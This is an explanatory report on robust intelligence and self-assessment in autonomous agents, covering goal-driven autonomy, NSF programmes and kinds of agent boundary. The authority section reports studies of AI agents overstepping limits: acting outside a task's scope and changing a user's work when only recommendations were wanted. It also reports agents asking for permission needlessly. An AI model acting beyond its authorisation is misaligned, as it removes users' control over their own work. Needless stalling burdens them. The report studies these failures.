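# Robust intelligence and why autonomous agents need to assess themselves

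## The robust intelligence problem and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence, the robust intelligence problem is how to build agents that keep working in situations their designers did not foresee. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a robot, a driverless car or a program that plays a strategy game. Researchers on goal reasoning study agents that can form, choose and change their own goals. They link the problem to self-assessment, arguing that an agent should be aware of its own boundaries (roughly, the limits within which it behaves as it should) and notice when it has passed them. "Robust intelligence" is also the name of a research programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which in 2015 asked for work on much the same ability.

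### A vehicle and a fence

On 13 March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen teams qualified, two withdrew before the start, and no vehicle got further than mile 7.4. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each run ended. Team Caltech's vehicle veered off the course at mile 1.3, went through a fence, turned back towards the road and could not get through the fence again. SciAutonics I left the route at mile 0.75 and sat for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the way back. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with its engine running, because it used too little throttle to climb.

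A year later, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis used the race as an example of what they consider perhaps the most important problem in AI. They write that one entry kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. They do not name the vehicle, but DARPA's list includes only one fence, so they probably mean Team Caltech's. They argue that, even without better fence detection, the system would have taken the first step towards getting out of trouble if it had known it was supposed to make forward progress and noticed that it was making none.

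This failing is called brittleness. A brittle system does the task its designers specified but fails completely when a perturbation takes it even slightly outside that specification. Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. Their other example is a satellite whose operators commanded it to turn and look at an object away from Earth, but didn't command it to turn back. Once it had turned, it couldn't receive further commands, and the operators lost it. A satellite with a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have treated the silence as a sign that something was wrong.

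In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues use the term defensive design for listing the possible failures in advance and writing a response to each. They think this approach often cannot keep up, because the list grows as the system gains abilities and has more contact with the real world. Their evidence is the race, in which every vehicle had been good enough to be invited but still met a situation it was unprepared for. In their view, learning does not remove the difficulty, because a learning process also works only within the space its designers laid out.

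All of this was diagnosed after the fact, and nobody sent the same vehicle back to the same fence with a progress monitor on board. Some of the failures on DARPA's list would have ended the run even if the vehicle had noticed them at once. Virginia Tech's vehicle, for example, locked its brakes in the start area. Anderson and Perlis claim only that an agent that realises something is wrong, without knowing what, can still ask for help, try things at random, or give up and work on something else, none of which the vehicle at the fence did.

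### States, actions, plans and goals

Most research on goal reasoning borrows its vocabulary from automated planning. The literature often uses naval settings, so the example here is a naval convoy on its way to deliver equipment.

A state describes the world at one moment: where each ship is, how much fuel it has and what it carries. An action, such as sailing from one waypoint to the next, changes the state. The action model lists each action's preconditions, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. For example, sailing a leg requires enough fuel, moves the ship and uses up some of the fuel. A goal is a condition the agent is trying to make true, in this case that the equipment is at its destination. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds.

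Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, represents the environment as a tuple M = (S, A, E, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and E the set of exogenous events, which the agent does not cause, such as a storm. The function γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2^S takes a state and an action or event and returns the set of states that may follow. In classical planning, a planner receives an initial state, a goal g and the action model, and returns a plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. This simplifies the problem by assuming that nobody monitors the plan's execution and that the agent cannot change g. Many planning researchers have relaxed one of these assumptions, and goal reasoning drops both. Aha also does not assume that the model is complete or correct, which is important for an agent that will encounter things its designers left out.

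### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known model of how an agent might change its goals in response to surprise. In goal-driven autonomy (GDA), the planner produces a plan and a matching series of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, which describe what should be true after each action. The agent then executes the plan and runs through four steps. In *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, Dannenhauer illustrates these steps with the convoy example, adapted from the 2010 paper, in which an escort vessel identifies an unknown contact along the route.

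1. Discrepancy detection. After action aᵢ the agent compares its observations with χᵢ. The plan implied a clear passage and there is an unknown vessel nearby, so the agent records a discrepancy d.
2. Explanation generation. From d, the state before the action and the state after it, the agent hypothesises a cause e. The contact might be a fishing boat, say, or a hostile submarine.
3. Goal formulation. Given d, e and the current state, the agent generates a new goal g′. Dannenhauer mentions two candidates: abort the mission and take the vessels back to the port they left, or hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the contact.
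4. Goal management. The agent keeps a set of pending goals, updates it with g′, and selects the one that goes to the planner next. Delivery can stay in the set while the escorts investigate.

The planner then makes a plan for the selected goal, with fresh expectations, and the cycle starts again.

Each step depends on the one before. If the agent mistakes a submarine for a fishing boat, the third step will produce a sensible goal for the wrong situation. GDA does not prevent this, because it is a framework that does not specify algorithms or representations for any of the steps. The 2010 agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), supplied these for a Navy training simulation. It used hand-written principles to derive a new goal from an explanation, and fixed intensity levels to prioritize goals. Aha notes that the GDA model also does not represent constraints on goals and has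 no process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan can no longer be executed. He and his colleagues later built a fuller model, the Goal Lifecycle, to fill these gaps.

### A new goal or a new plan

An agent could also respond to the contact by replanning. It would keep the goal and look for another sequence of actions that gets the equipment delivered from the present state. Replanning is the right response to many surprises, and a GDA agent can do it too, but a GDA agent can also change its goal. Aha reports a formalism by Michael Cox in which a function β(s, g) → g′ takes the current state and goal and returns a goal, possibly a different one. For an agent that only replans, β always returns g.

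A pure replanner may find nothing to repair in the convoy's plan, because the unknown contact need not block any leg of the route or violate any precondition. On paper the plan still leads to delivery, but delivery may not be the right goal at the moment. Dannenhauer gives this as an underlying motivation for GDA, since an agent that meets an anomaly may do better to change its goal than to look for a new way of reaching the old one. Similarly, in one of ARTUE's test scenarios, the agent is transporting cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm comes up. It acquires the goals of finding shelter and of rescuing people from a sinking ship, and replanning the cargo runs would not have led to the rescue.

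Aha says that agents often don't need goal reasoning. If a human operator is always available, the operator can redirect the agent. If the designers can write down a complete function from situations to goals, F: S → G, the agent only has to look up the goal. Goal reasoning is for the remaining cases. His example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, which may go for weeks without contact with its operators, among fishing nets, mines and currents, with sonar that gives a poor picture of its surroundings. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (2022) similarly distinguishes standard autonomous systems, which generate behaviour for goals they are given, from a GDA agent, which recognises a problem independently and turns its explanation of the problem into a goal.

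Researchers disagree about whether this requires a separate goal-reasoning component. Molineaux and colleagues reported that every component of ARTUE was necessary and contributed to its performance. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) consider this weak evidence, because an engine stops when its carburettor is removed, yet fuel injection may be better. They argue that a capable planner can do all of this without a separate component.

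Their agent's only goal is to keep its total cost low. It is a Navy ship on a small grid, guarding cargo ships against submarines that it can detect only from one square away. Each move costs 1. A hit on the Navy ship costs 10 and losing it costs 40, while the costs for a cargo ship are 20 and 80. Before each move, the agent samples possible worlds that fit its observations, plans ahead in each of them for every available action, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. This method is called hindsight optimisation. Over 200 random worlds, the agent did better than fixed patrols and a patrol that went to help ships under attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The agent also began to patrol, although nobody had given it a goal or rule about patrolling.

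The experiment is fair evidence that a good enough planner can change goals through ordinary planning. It does not show that GDA is worse, since McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE on their grid, and their two kinds of patrol only resemble the baselines from the earlier work. For the robust intelligence problem, what the agent had before it started seems more important than its architecture. McKenney and Ruml's agent had the prices, the maximum number of submarines, and an inaccurate but reasonable model of submarine behaviour. None of its sampled worlds would have included a storm off an iceberg. ARTUE's principles and intensity levels were also written in advance, so with either design somebody had to anticipate the kind of event, if not the event itself.

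### The name: a funding programme and a letter

NSF had a programme called Robust Intelligence before Molineaux and colleagues published their model. *Robust Intelligence*, NSF's programme description as it stood in 2008, contrasts robust intelligence with systems that use limited-reasoning strategies or address problems in narrow contexts. It describes robust systems as flexible and resourceful, using a variety of modelling or reasoning approaches and real-world data in real time, with a level of adaptability "seen in humans and animals". The topics ranged from computer vision and speech to neuroscience and rescue robots. The description treats robustness as breadth and does not require a system to recognise its own limits.

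NSF introduced self-assessment in a 2015 Dear Colleague Letter, a notice telling researchers about a kind of work it would like to fund. *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* argues that truly robust behaviour requires systems to assess themselves, recognise their own limits, "accurately predict their own breakdown", and act appropriately. The usual measures of performance, such as classification rates, word-error rates and task completion, give a very incomplete picture of how useful a system will be in the real world. For example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time may give no sign of which answers are wrong. NSF had in mind systems whose inputs are incomplete, erroneous or manipulated by an adversary, and systems that learn, modify themselves or meet new situations after deployment.

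The letter has five research topics:

- measures of performance uncertainty;
- self-diagnosis;
- ways to ensure a system's behaviour after deployment;
- self-inspection and self-repair;
- changes of behaviour when the system is not behaving as expected.

The letter, which NSF has since archived, brought no new money. NSF stated that this was neither a special competition nor a new programme, and that proposals would compete with all others for the core budget. The letter cites growing interest among researchers the programme already served, so it is better evidence of an existing concern than of a new direction.

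A little later, the concern got its own NSF programme, *Smart and Autonomous Systems*. In 2018 the programme offered about $12 million for research on physical systems such as robots, self-driving vehicles and smart grids, and excluded purely software agents. According to its call for proposals, most current systems could not handle novel situations or even understand "when they are outside their areas of expertise". One example of its goals was an autonomous vehicle that recognises when the conditions around it, or its own condition, are incompatible with self-driving.

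The Robust Intelligence programme still exists. As of June 2026, NSF describes it as covering artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, human language technologies and computational neuroscience, and sends robotics proposals to a separate programme. The synopsis still includes flexibility and resourcefulness, now alongside creativity and "long-term reflection", but it doesn't include self-assessment.

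### The problem as goal reasoning states it

The 2015 letter listed two programme directors as contacts, including Hector Munoz-Avila, who also researches goal reasoning at Lehigh University. In 2016 Dannenhauer, a co-author of his who was then also at Lehigh, described his own research as enabling agents to monitor themselves and so detect when their behaviour "has exceeded their boundaries". In *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents* (2020), Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila name the robust intelligence problem as one of the main motivations for goal reasoning. They explain it as the problem of agents that can assess themselves, in the sense that "they are aware of their own boundaries".

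The letter and the paper are probably connected, since they share a name, a vocabulary and a person. The extent of the connection is less clear. The paper acknowledges an NSF grant and two from the Office of Naval Research, but it does not cite the letter, and the person listed as the letter's contact may not have written it. The idea is older than both. Anderson and Perlis were asking for agents that notice when something is amiss in 2005, and discrepancy detection was part of GDA from the start.

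Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila base their version of the problem on the premise that an agent cannot feasibly plan ahead for every contingency it may meet, or replan for every one. The agent therefore needs a way to tell which changes matter to its course of action, and they use expectations for this. The agent computes these expectations from the plan, the goals, the initial state, the action model and the last action it executed.

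That is much narrower than what NSF had asked for five years earlier. A rover with such expectations can discover halfway through a trip that it is burning more fuel than planned, or that it no longer has enough to finish, but it cannot use them to estimate the probability of failure before it sets out.

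## What counts as a boundary and as self-assessment

*Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* (Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, 2021) defines self-assessment in goal reasoning as an agent's capability to compute its own boundaries. It offers expectations as one way to do this, since they define the boundaries of a course of action. A boundary in this sense is specific to a plan, so if a rover takes a different route, it gets different expectations and a different boundary.

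Other researchers use the word, or similar words, for limits that don't depend on a particular plan. A driverless car may meet weather it cannot handle, roads its designers never considered and streets where the law does not let it drive. This report makes its own division into four kinds of boundary: the course that the plan predicts, what the agent can do well, the conditions its designers built it for, and what it has permission to do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes a similar division in a general design for autonomous agents, which treats an agent's competencies, its authority and the norms that apply to it as separate items.

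### Four kinds of boundary

An agent crosses the boundary of its plan when it observes something that does not satisfy an expectation. The location of that boundary depends on which predictions the agent checks. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, give the example of a vehicle that comes across unexpected mud away from its route. If the agent compares the entire observed state with the predicted one, the mud is a discrepancy and may trigger needless replanning, but if it checks only the accumulated effects of its own actions, it drives on. So the designer has to choose where to set even this boundary, which is probably the easiest of the four to compute.

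The boundary of competence separates the tasks an agent does well enough from those it does not. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, define competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of an agent for it to carry out tasks to a desired standard. The evaluator is a person outside the system, so the same robot can be competent for one customer and not for another. A robot that delivers four parcels out of five may be good enough for advertising leaflets but not for blood samples. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, add that proficiency is relative to a goal, an environment and a system configuration, meaning the agent's available sensors, actuators and computing resources. A robot that reaches a goal in one building with every sensor working has shown proficiency only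 under those conditions. To show broader proficiency, it would have to reach the same goal in a range of environments and with some of its parts failing.

A driverless car system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) cites a standard definition, which covers environmental conditions, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has adapted the idea to machine-learning components. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the concept remains vague and can mean either the conditions in which engineers would like the system to work or the ones they can specify. These may differ greatly, because designers often turn to machine learning when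 they cannot write a full specification. Some monitors therefore check variables such as the state of the vehicle, while others check the ranges and distributions of the input data.

The last boundary is authority. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) represents it explicitly with a function κ(s, a), which returns the levels of autonomy that the agent may use for action a in state s. The paper's example has four levels: a person performs the action, the agent asks for approval first, the agent acts while a person stands by to override it, or the agent acts alone. The limits can be technical, legal or ethical, or just a temporary precaution. The paper describes competence separately, as the highest level that the system can handle without a person overriding it. In Sifakis's example of the same distinction, every autonomous car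 needs to be able to drive safely, but only a police car has the authority to stop other vehicles.

One restriction often marks several boundaries. Basich and colleagues mention a vehicle that at first has permission to drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather. This restriction limits the vehicle's authority, reflects a guess at its competence and probably describes the conditions it was designed for. After deployment, these boundaries can stop coinciding. The vehicle may learn to drive well in rain long before anyone permits it to do so. It may also have permission to do something it does badly, since early tests can make a system look more competent than it is.

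### Four test cases

In an example from Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and has to make four moves and light a beacon. According to its action model, each move uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units. After three moves the rover should have between 6.7 and 7.3 units left, and it needs at least 1.1 for the final move. If the gauge shows 5, the rover has crossed the boundary of its plan, but it can probably still light the beacon. It will notice the problem only if it compares its fuel with the predicted effects of the moves it has already made, because 5 units is enough for the remaining move.

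However, the check on remaining fuel relies on the figure of 1.1, which comes from the same action model that the gauge reading has just given reason to doubt. A rover that has used 5 units in three moves is burning about 1.7 per move, so if it had 1.5 left before the final move, it would pass the check and then run out of fuel. The rover also cannot tell from the fuel gauge alone why it is using more fuel than expected. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues distinguish failures in the environment, such as mud, from failures in the agent's knowledge, such as a mechanical fault that makes the action model wrong for this vehicle. Mud might mean that the rover has left its design conditions, while a fault might mean that it is no longer competent to finish.

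A robot may also succeed by luck outside its design conditions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a driverless vehicle that has left its operational design domain without detecting that it has done so. The vehicle may go on driving normally, but nobody can guarantee that it could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, after a fault. Whether it manages one is "a matter of luck". The limit could be as ordinary as a delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90%, and a vehicle operating close to it could cross back and forth many times without detecting it.

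If no fault occurs and the vehicle arrives, it has crossed only the boundary of its design conditions, unless its permission to drive depends on the same limits. Every action had its predicted effect, and a review based on the outcome would count the trip as a success. The vehicle could have noticed the crossing only by checking the conditions themselves, which requires a stated limit for each condition and a way to measure it. Without a humidity sensor, it cannot tell that the air is too damp. Designers will not have set a limit for a condition they never thought of, so the agent needs some other way to recognise that its situation is new.

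An agent can also perform an action competently without having permission to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its instructions authorised, although neither the agent nor the person instructing it was malicious. Its example of a harmless case is an agent reacting to its own pull request (a proposed change to shared code). *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counts 498 instances of agents acting outside the intended scope of a task and another 52 of agents overstepping their role. One user wanted only recommendations, but the agent changed the work itself.

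Those changes may have been excellent. If so, the agent crossed only the boundary of its authority, and an estimate of its chance of success would not have revealed the problem. An accurate estimate could even make things worse if the agent treats a high chance of success as a reason to go ahead. The agent needs to compare each intended action with its permissions before it acts. The agent that Basich and colleagues describe does this by design, because its planner considers only policies that κ allows, and the agent must ask a person before it tries a level of autonomy that κ rules out. But somebody has to specify κ, and an agent that works from an instruction in ordinary language has to infer where its authority ends. It may assume too much authority or too little. *Babysitting AI Agents* also includes 81 instances of agents that asked for permission or input unnecessarily. Since these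 are counts of complaints, they don't show how often agents make either mistake.

Self-assessment helps least when a plan with a harmful goal runs exactly as expected. Suppose someone tells a warehouse robot to clear a corridor, and it stacks the boxes in front of a fire exit. Every box ends up where the plan predicted. The robot is good at moving boxes, it was designed for this kind of warehouse, and the person who gave the order had the right to give it. Unless someone has forbidden the robot to block exits, it has crossed none of the four boundaries.

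Expectations would not reveal the harm. In their 2021 paper, Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila prove that if the conditions required by the rest of the plan hold at a given moment, the rest of the plan will achieve the goals G, whether or not G is harmful. Gautam and colleagues come closer to the problem with goal alignment, their term for the match between an agent's rewards and the goal of the person it works for. They imagine an agent on a long mission with a separate program that recognises when a task is complete. If the world behaves as the agent's model predicts but the recogniser keeps reporting failure, the agent can conclude that its rewards do not match the goal. This would catch a badly specified goal but not the blocked exit, because the person did want an empty corridor and the recogniser would report success.

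To notice the harm, the robot would have to compare the goal with a standard independent of the goal, such as a rule that exits stay clear. Sifakis's design allows such standards both as norms and as invariant goals, which an agent must satisfy at all times. Once the designers include the rule, blocking the exit becomes an ordinary violation of authority that the robot can check for in advance. Israelsen and colleagues list alignment with the user's intent among five indicators of competence, but they provide computations for only two, neither of which is alignment.

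### Self-assessment and related notions

When others test an agent, they choose the tasks and usually know the right answers. An agent that assesses itself has only its own sensors, models and records, but it has them when it must act. Self-assessment still depends on other people. For Israelsen and colleagues, an outside evaluator sets the standard that the agent measures itself against. Somebody also has to check the agent's assessments, since its perceived competence may not match its actual competence.

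Some recent experiments fall between self-assessment and outside assessment. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write software and a second agent estimate whether it would work. Both agents were built on the same language model, but the second had a different prompt and different information. The researchers call the estimate P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". The "I" refers to the model rather than the agent that wrote the code, so the procedure also resembles a review by a colleague with identical training. This report counts it as self-assessment because the estimate uses no outside judge or answer key.

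Self-monitoring is the part of self-assessment that an agent does during execution, by comparing observations with expectations. The vehicle at the fence in the Mojave Desert needed little more than this. But an agent that only monitors itself cannot turn down a task before starting or learn from it after finishing. Self-monitoring tracks the agent's actions in the world, while tracking its own reasoning is metacognition, which needs different expectations.

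The explanation step in goal-driven autonomy serves the agent, and no user need see the result, so it differs from explaining a decision to a user. Israelsen and colleagues object that methods for explaining decisions to users usually assume that the agent can already do the task. These methods do not let the agent judge whether it should be given the task or whether it has exceeded its limits. A convincing explanation can also accompany a wrong assessment. In one trial by Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewing agent gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct and added a sensible-sounding reason, but the repair failed. Gautam and colleagues treat explanation as one level of self-assessment, alongside detecting, quantifying and predicting success or failure.

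Under these definitions, an agent can be "aware" of its boundaries without being conscious. Sifakis uses "self-awareness" to mean a function that checks internal conditions such as battery charge and, when one fails, determines a set of goals that could restore it, such as recharging at one of two stations or replacing the battery. Cox (2005), in *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents*, describes machine self-awareness as self-interpretation, which means understanding oneself well enough to generate goals for improving one's knowledge. He thinks equating this with conscious experience misses the point. His program, INTRO, plays a simplified computer game in which it attributes a monster's scream to hunger and forms the goal of feeding it. INTRO has a symbol for itself but never uses it in its reasoning. Cox finds this less than satisfactory and calls the program only an introduction.

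### Before, during and after a task

An agent can assess itself at three points in time, each for a different purpose. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates all three on a Nao, a small humanoid robot asked to dance.

Before a task, the agent judges whether it can do it, how, and whether other goals should come first. For this it needs to know each action's preconditions and effects and how likely the action is to succeed. The Nao listed the seven steps of its dance and gave a probability of 0.9, which the researchers had supplied. Only an assessment at this stage can keep an agent from starting something it should not. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large language models, also mentions using the estimate to decide how many turns or how much thinking to give a task, or whether to hand it to a stronger model.

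During the task, the agent combines a record of what it has done with an estimate for what remains. When the researchers paused the dance, the Nao could name its previous, current and next steps. But its probability of success was still 0.9, because the program calculated it for the whole dance even after the robot had completed part of it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a more exact target for language-model agents. At step t, the agent's confidence should be close to P(Y = 1 | hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far and Y = 1 if the agent eventually solves the task. The target is eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step, because several actions may be right at the same point in a long task.

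The confidence concerns the outcome and can disagree with expectations, which concern the predicted course. The rover with 5 units of fuel has violated an expectation but still has a good chance of lighting the beacon. An agent could also satisfy every expectation so far while following a plan that cannot work, if its action model is wrong about a later step.

After the task, the agent can assess what happened, why, and what it should do differently, if it has kept a record. Frasca and colleagues implemented only part of this. After one successful dance, their Nao robot raised its estimated probability of success from 0.9 to about 0.917. It could not yet analyse why an action had failed, and it recorded successes without their circumstances, so a dance on a clear floor would count the same as one in a cluttered room. A robot with this kind of memory would become more confident after a lucky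 success outside its design conditions.

An agent does not necessarily judge better at the end, when it has the most information. Kaddour and colleagues compared assessments made before, during and after the work on 100 programming tasks. Before the work, the assessing agent saw the task and the existing code. Partway through, it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished repair but not the test results. For all three models, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than an ordinary review afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work did not clearly help. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking repair may distract the agent from the difficulty of the task.

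## The argument that agents need to know their boundaries

Researchers on goal reasoning argue for self-assessment mainly from what designers, planners and human supervisors cannot do. The parts of the argument appear in different papers. Put together, they run like this:

1. No designer or planner can provide in advance for every contingency an agent may meet.
2. An agent cannot replan for every contingency either.
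3. An agent that cannot tell when the assumptions behind its plan have failed will go on acting on them.
4. The agent is often the only party in a position to notice the failure in time.

The conclusion is that a robust agent must assess itself.

Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila cite a position paper by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, for their premise that an agent cannot feasibly plan ahead or replan for every contingency. Ghallab and colleagues are more cautious than the citation suggests. They call foreseeing everything "unpractical in realistic complex domains", and replanning at every surprise "hard to do in practice at run-time". The claim about failed assumptions comes from the work on brittleness. Anderson, Fults and colleagues (2008) write in *A Self-Help Guide For Autonomous Systems* that artificial systems typically don't notice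 when things go wrong, because they depend on their designers to program a response to every eventuality. The claim about who can notice comes from Anderson and Perlis, who ask for agents that can work where people cannot constantly supervise them.

Without that last claim, the argument shows only that the agent, a person or another machine has to notice when a plan's assumptions fail. Whether it must be the agent itself depends on who is in a position to notice, and even proponents of the claim limit it to some settings.

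### Providing for everything in advance

The main example in Ghallab and colleagues is a system for managing the port of Bremen, which handles about 6 million cars of 18 brands a year and has over 120,000 storage places. At the top level, the plan is the same for every car (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver), and a person can write it by hand. Carrying out each step is difficult because a car may arrive damaged, a storage area may close, a truck may be late, or a gate may reject a ship's request to unload. Some methods require designers to analyse every case beforehand and write the response by hand, which Ghallab and colleagues consider hard in a place that changes so much.

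Contingency planning offers a more systematic answer. The planner produces a policy, which assigns an action to every state the agent might reach, rather than a single sequence of actions. As before, γ(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when the agent does a in s. The planner looks for a policy π such that, for every state s that π covers, every state in γ(s, π(s)) is also covered and none is forbidden. If it finds one, the agent has an action for every outcome in the model and can stay safe without judging how well it is doing.

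Such plans can become very large. A convoy with three possible outcomes on each of ten legs has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, although many of them end in the same state, so the policy may be far smaller than the tree of histories. Ghallab and colleagues describe a trade-off between a large plan that succeeds under all known contingencies and a partial plan that leaves some decisions until the agent has seen more. They say researchers need to understand this trade-off much better.

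A more basic limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. The guarantee has the form "if everything that happens is in γ, the agent stays safe", but the policy doesn't check whether that condition holds. Ghallab and colleagues point out that formalisms for planning under uncertainty often take all possible objects, states, events and outcomes as given. Israelsen and colleagues similarly argue that formal methods need strong assumptions about the task and become unreliable when those assumptions are uncertain. A good contingent plan reduces the number of surprises, but a person or a system still has to watch for the rest. Ghallab and colleagues propose stating the model's assumptions explicitly so that the system can verify during execution that they still hold.

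Engineers can also change an agent's environment instead of its plan. Robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and automated warehouses work in fixed surroundings or do a single task, and Ghallab and colleagues say that the builders of these machines "wisely" engineered the hard problems out of the environment. The claim that nobody can provide for every contingency is close to false for such machines. The argument gives no reason to equip them with a self-assessing planner, but it does apply to agents that do varied work in open environments.

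Learned policies pose a more serious challenge, because a policy trained on enough varied data might respond sensibly to situations that nobody listed. Sifakis calls the idea that reasoning will emerge from more data and computing power a "technically unfounded gamble", and writes that today's agents fail when they face the unpredictability of the physical world. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals, warns that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance under unprecedented conditions. It also describes how systems can fail silently by reporting unjustified confidence on inputs unlike their training data.

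A position article and a funding call do not measure how far learned policies generalise, and better policies could make Sifakis's judgement out of date. But generalising more widely does not enable an agent to recognise where its competence ends. A vacuum cleaner's working area may end at a doorstep that anyone can see. A learned policy may cope with far more situations, but nobody has mapped its limit, and its builders may discover that limit only when the policy fails. If failures become rare and minor enough, it may be reasonable to leave them unmonitored, but that depends on knowing how often they happen and how much harm they do.

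In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues narrow the claim about providing for situations in advance. They agree that storing a solution for every unanticipated situation is impractical, but contend that an agent needs only a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies. Designers can provide general remedies, such as asking for help or giving up, without foreseeing the particular trouble. The agent must still recognize when to use these remedies, or it will keep driving at a fence even though it can ask for help.

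### Replanning at every surprise

Replanning takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. Ghallab and colleagues note that such changes can make planning problems complicated or, in the worst case, undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves all of them. Margins of error help, since a rover whose plan allows for a range of fuel use need not revise it after every small variation. But Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila observe that an agent may meet conditions that push a value outside its range.

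This is the weakest part of the argument. McKenney and Ruml's ship, which guarded cargo vessels against submarines, made a new plan before every move, so it did not need to detect a discrepancy first. Planning took little computation because the grid was small, but faster computers and planners will extend the same approach to larger problems. Whether an agent can replan constantly depends on the domain.

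Agents would need to assess themselves even if replanning took no time or computation, because a replanner starts from the latest observation but keeps the same action model. The rover in the earlier example burns about 1.7 units of fuel per move, while its model predicts at most 1.1. Suppose it has four moves left and 5 units of fuel. The planner approves the route because the predicted need is at most 4.4 units, but the fuel will last only about three moves. If the rover replans after every move, it finds the shortfall halfway along the route, with fuel for about one more move. If it had compared its first gauge reading with the model's prediction, it would have known before those four moves that something was wrong with the vehicle, the ground or the model.

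Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, points out that replanning also leaves out the reason for a goal, because a classical planning problem doesn't record why anyone wants it. In Cox's toy-blocks example, a planner told to put one block on another will repair its plan whenever the arrangement is disturbed. It will do the same if the upper block represents the roof of a house, there to keep out the rain. A missing roof threatens nothing while the house is empty, but once somebody has moved in, rain could damage their possessions. A planner without the reason for the goal cannot tell these cases apart, so a person has to decide when the goal should change.

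This argument supports goal reasoning more than it supports self-assessment, because an agent could know why it is building a roof without knowing that it builds roofs badly. The argument still counts against replacing monitoring entirely with replanning, since an event can change which goal matters without blocking the plan, as the unknown contact did for the convoy.

### Acting on an assumption that has failed

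Schmill and colleagues write that automated systems often fail to detect that they are no longer performing their function. They attribute this to a lack of explicit expectations, which people have. Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila saw a simple case in simulation, where rovers that tracked the effects of their past actions, but not whether the next action was still possible, tried to light beacons after losing the fuel they needed.

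Control engineering seems to provide a counterexample. A feedback controller measures how far a quantity is from its desired value and acts to reduce the difference. In the simplest version, the correction is u = K(r − y), where r is the desired value, y is the measured value and K is a constant. A car's cruise control can work this way and hold the speed close to 100 km/h on an unmapped hill. The controller computes an error, but it has no representation of the hill and no record of the assumption that the road is flat. The car behaves well even though that assumption has failed and the controller cannot detect the failure. Much of what looks like robustness in machines works this way, quickly and with little computation.

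So an agent unaware of a failed assumption will not always go on acting on it. But a controller relies on assumptions of its own. At the fence in the Mojave Desert, a cruise control would have measured a speed of zero, computed a large error and opened the throttle fully. Ghallab and colleagues give another example, a general-purpose transport robot. Its skill for avoiding obstacles can handle moving ones only if they do not approach too fast and the space ahead is not too cluttered, so the robot must check these conditions while it moves.

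Israelsen and colleagues count feedback control as a precedent for self-assessment, and as at least an informal proof that automated systems should be able to assess their own operational limits. Control engineers use calibrated models of uncertainty and leave design margins, so they can say how much disturbance a system will tolerate. The proof is informal because engineers calculate the margin from a model of the likely disturbances, and an unforeseen kind of disturbance may invalidate both the margin and the controller.

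The counterexample does reduce what an agent has to notice. The agent needs to detect only the failed assumptions that its controllers cannot handle. It can also manage with a shallow diagnosis. Ghallab and colleagues suggest that when a robot fails to open a door, the door may be locked, but if it has started to turn, there may be an obstacle behind it. That is enough for the robot to decide whether to look for an obstacle to move.

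### Who is in a position to notice

Aha's underwater vehicle may spend weeks without contact with its operators, which fits the claim that only the agent can notice a problem in time. Israelsen and colleagues add that even when people are nearby, users and designers can't easily see how an agent makes its decisions, and that the human ability to judge what another person can do doesn't carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in different ways.

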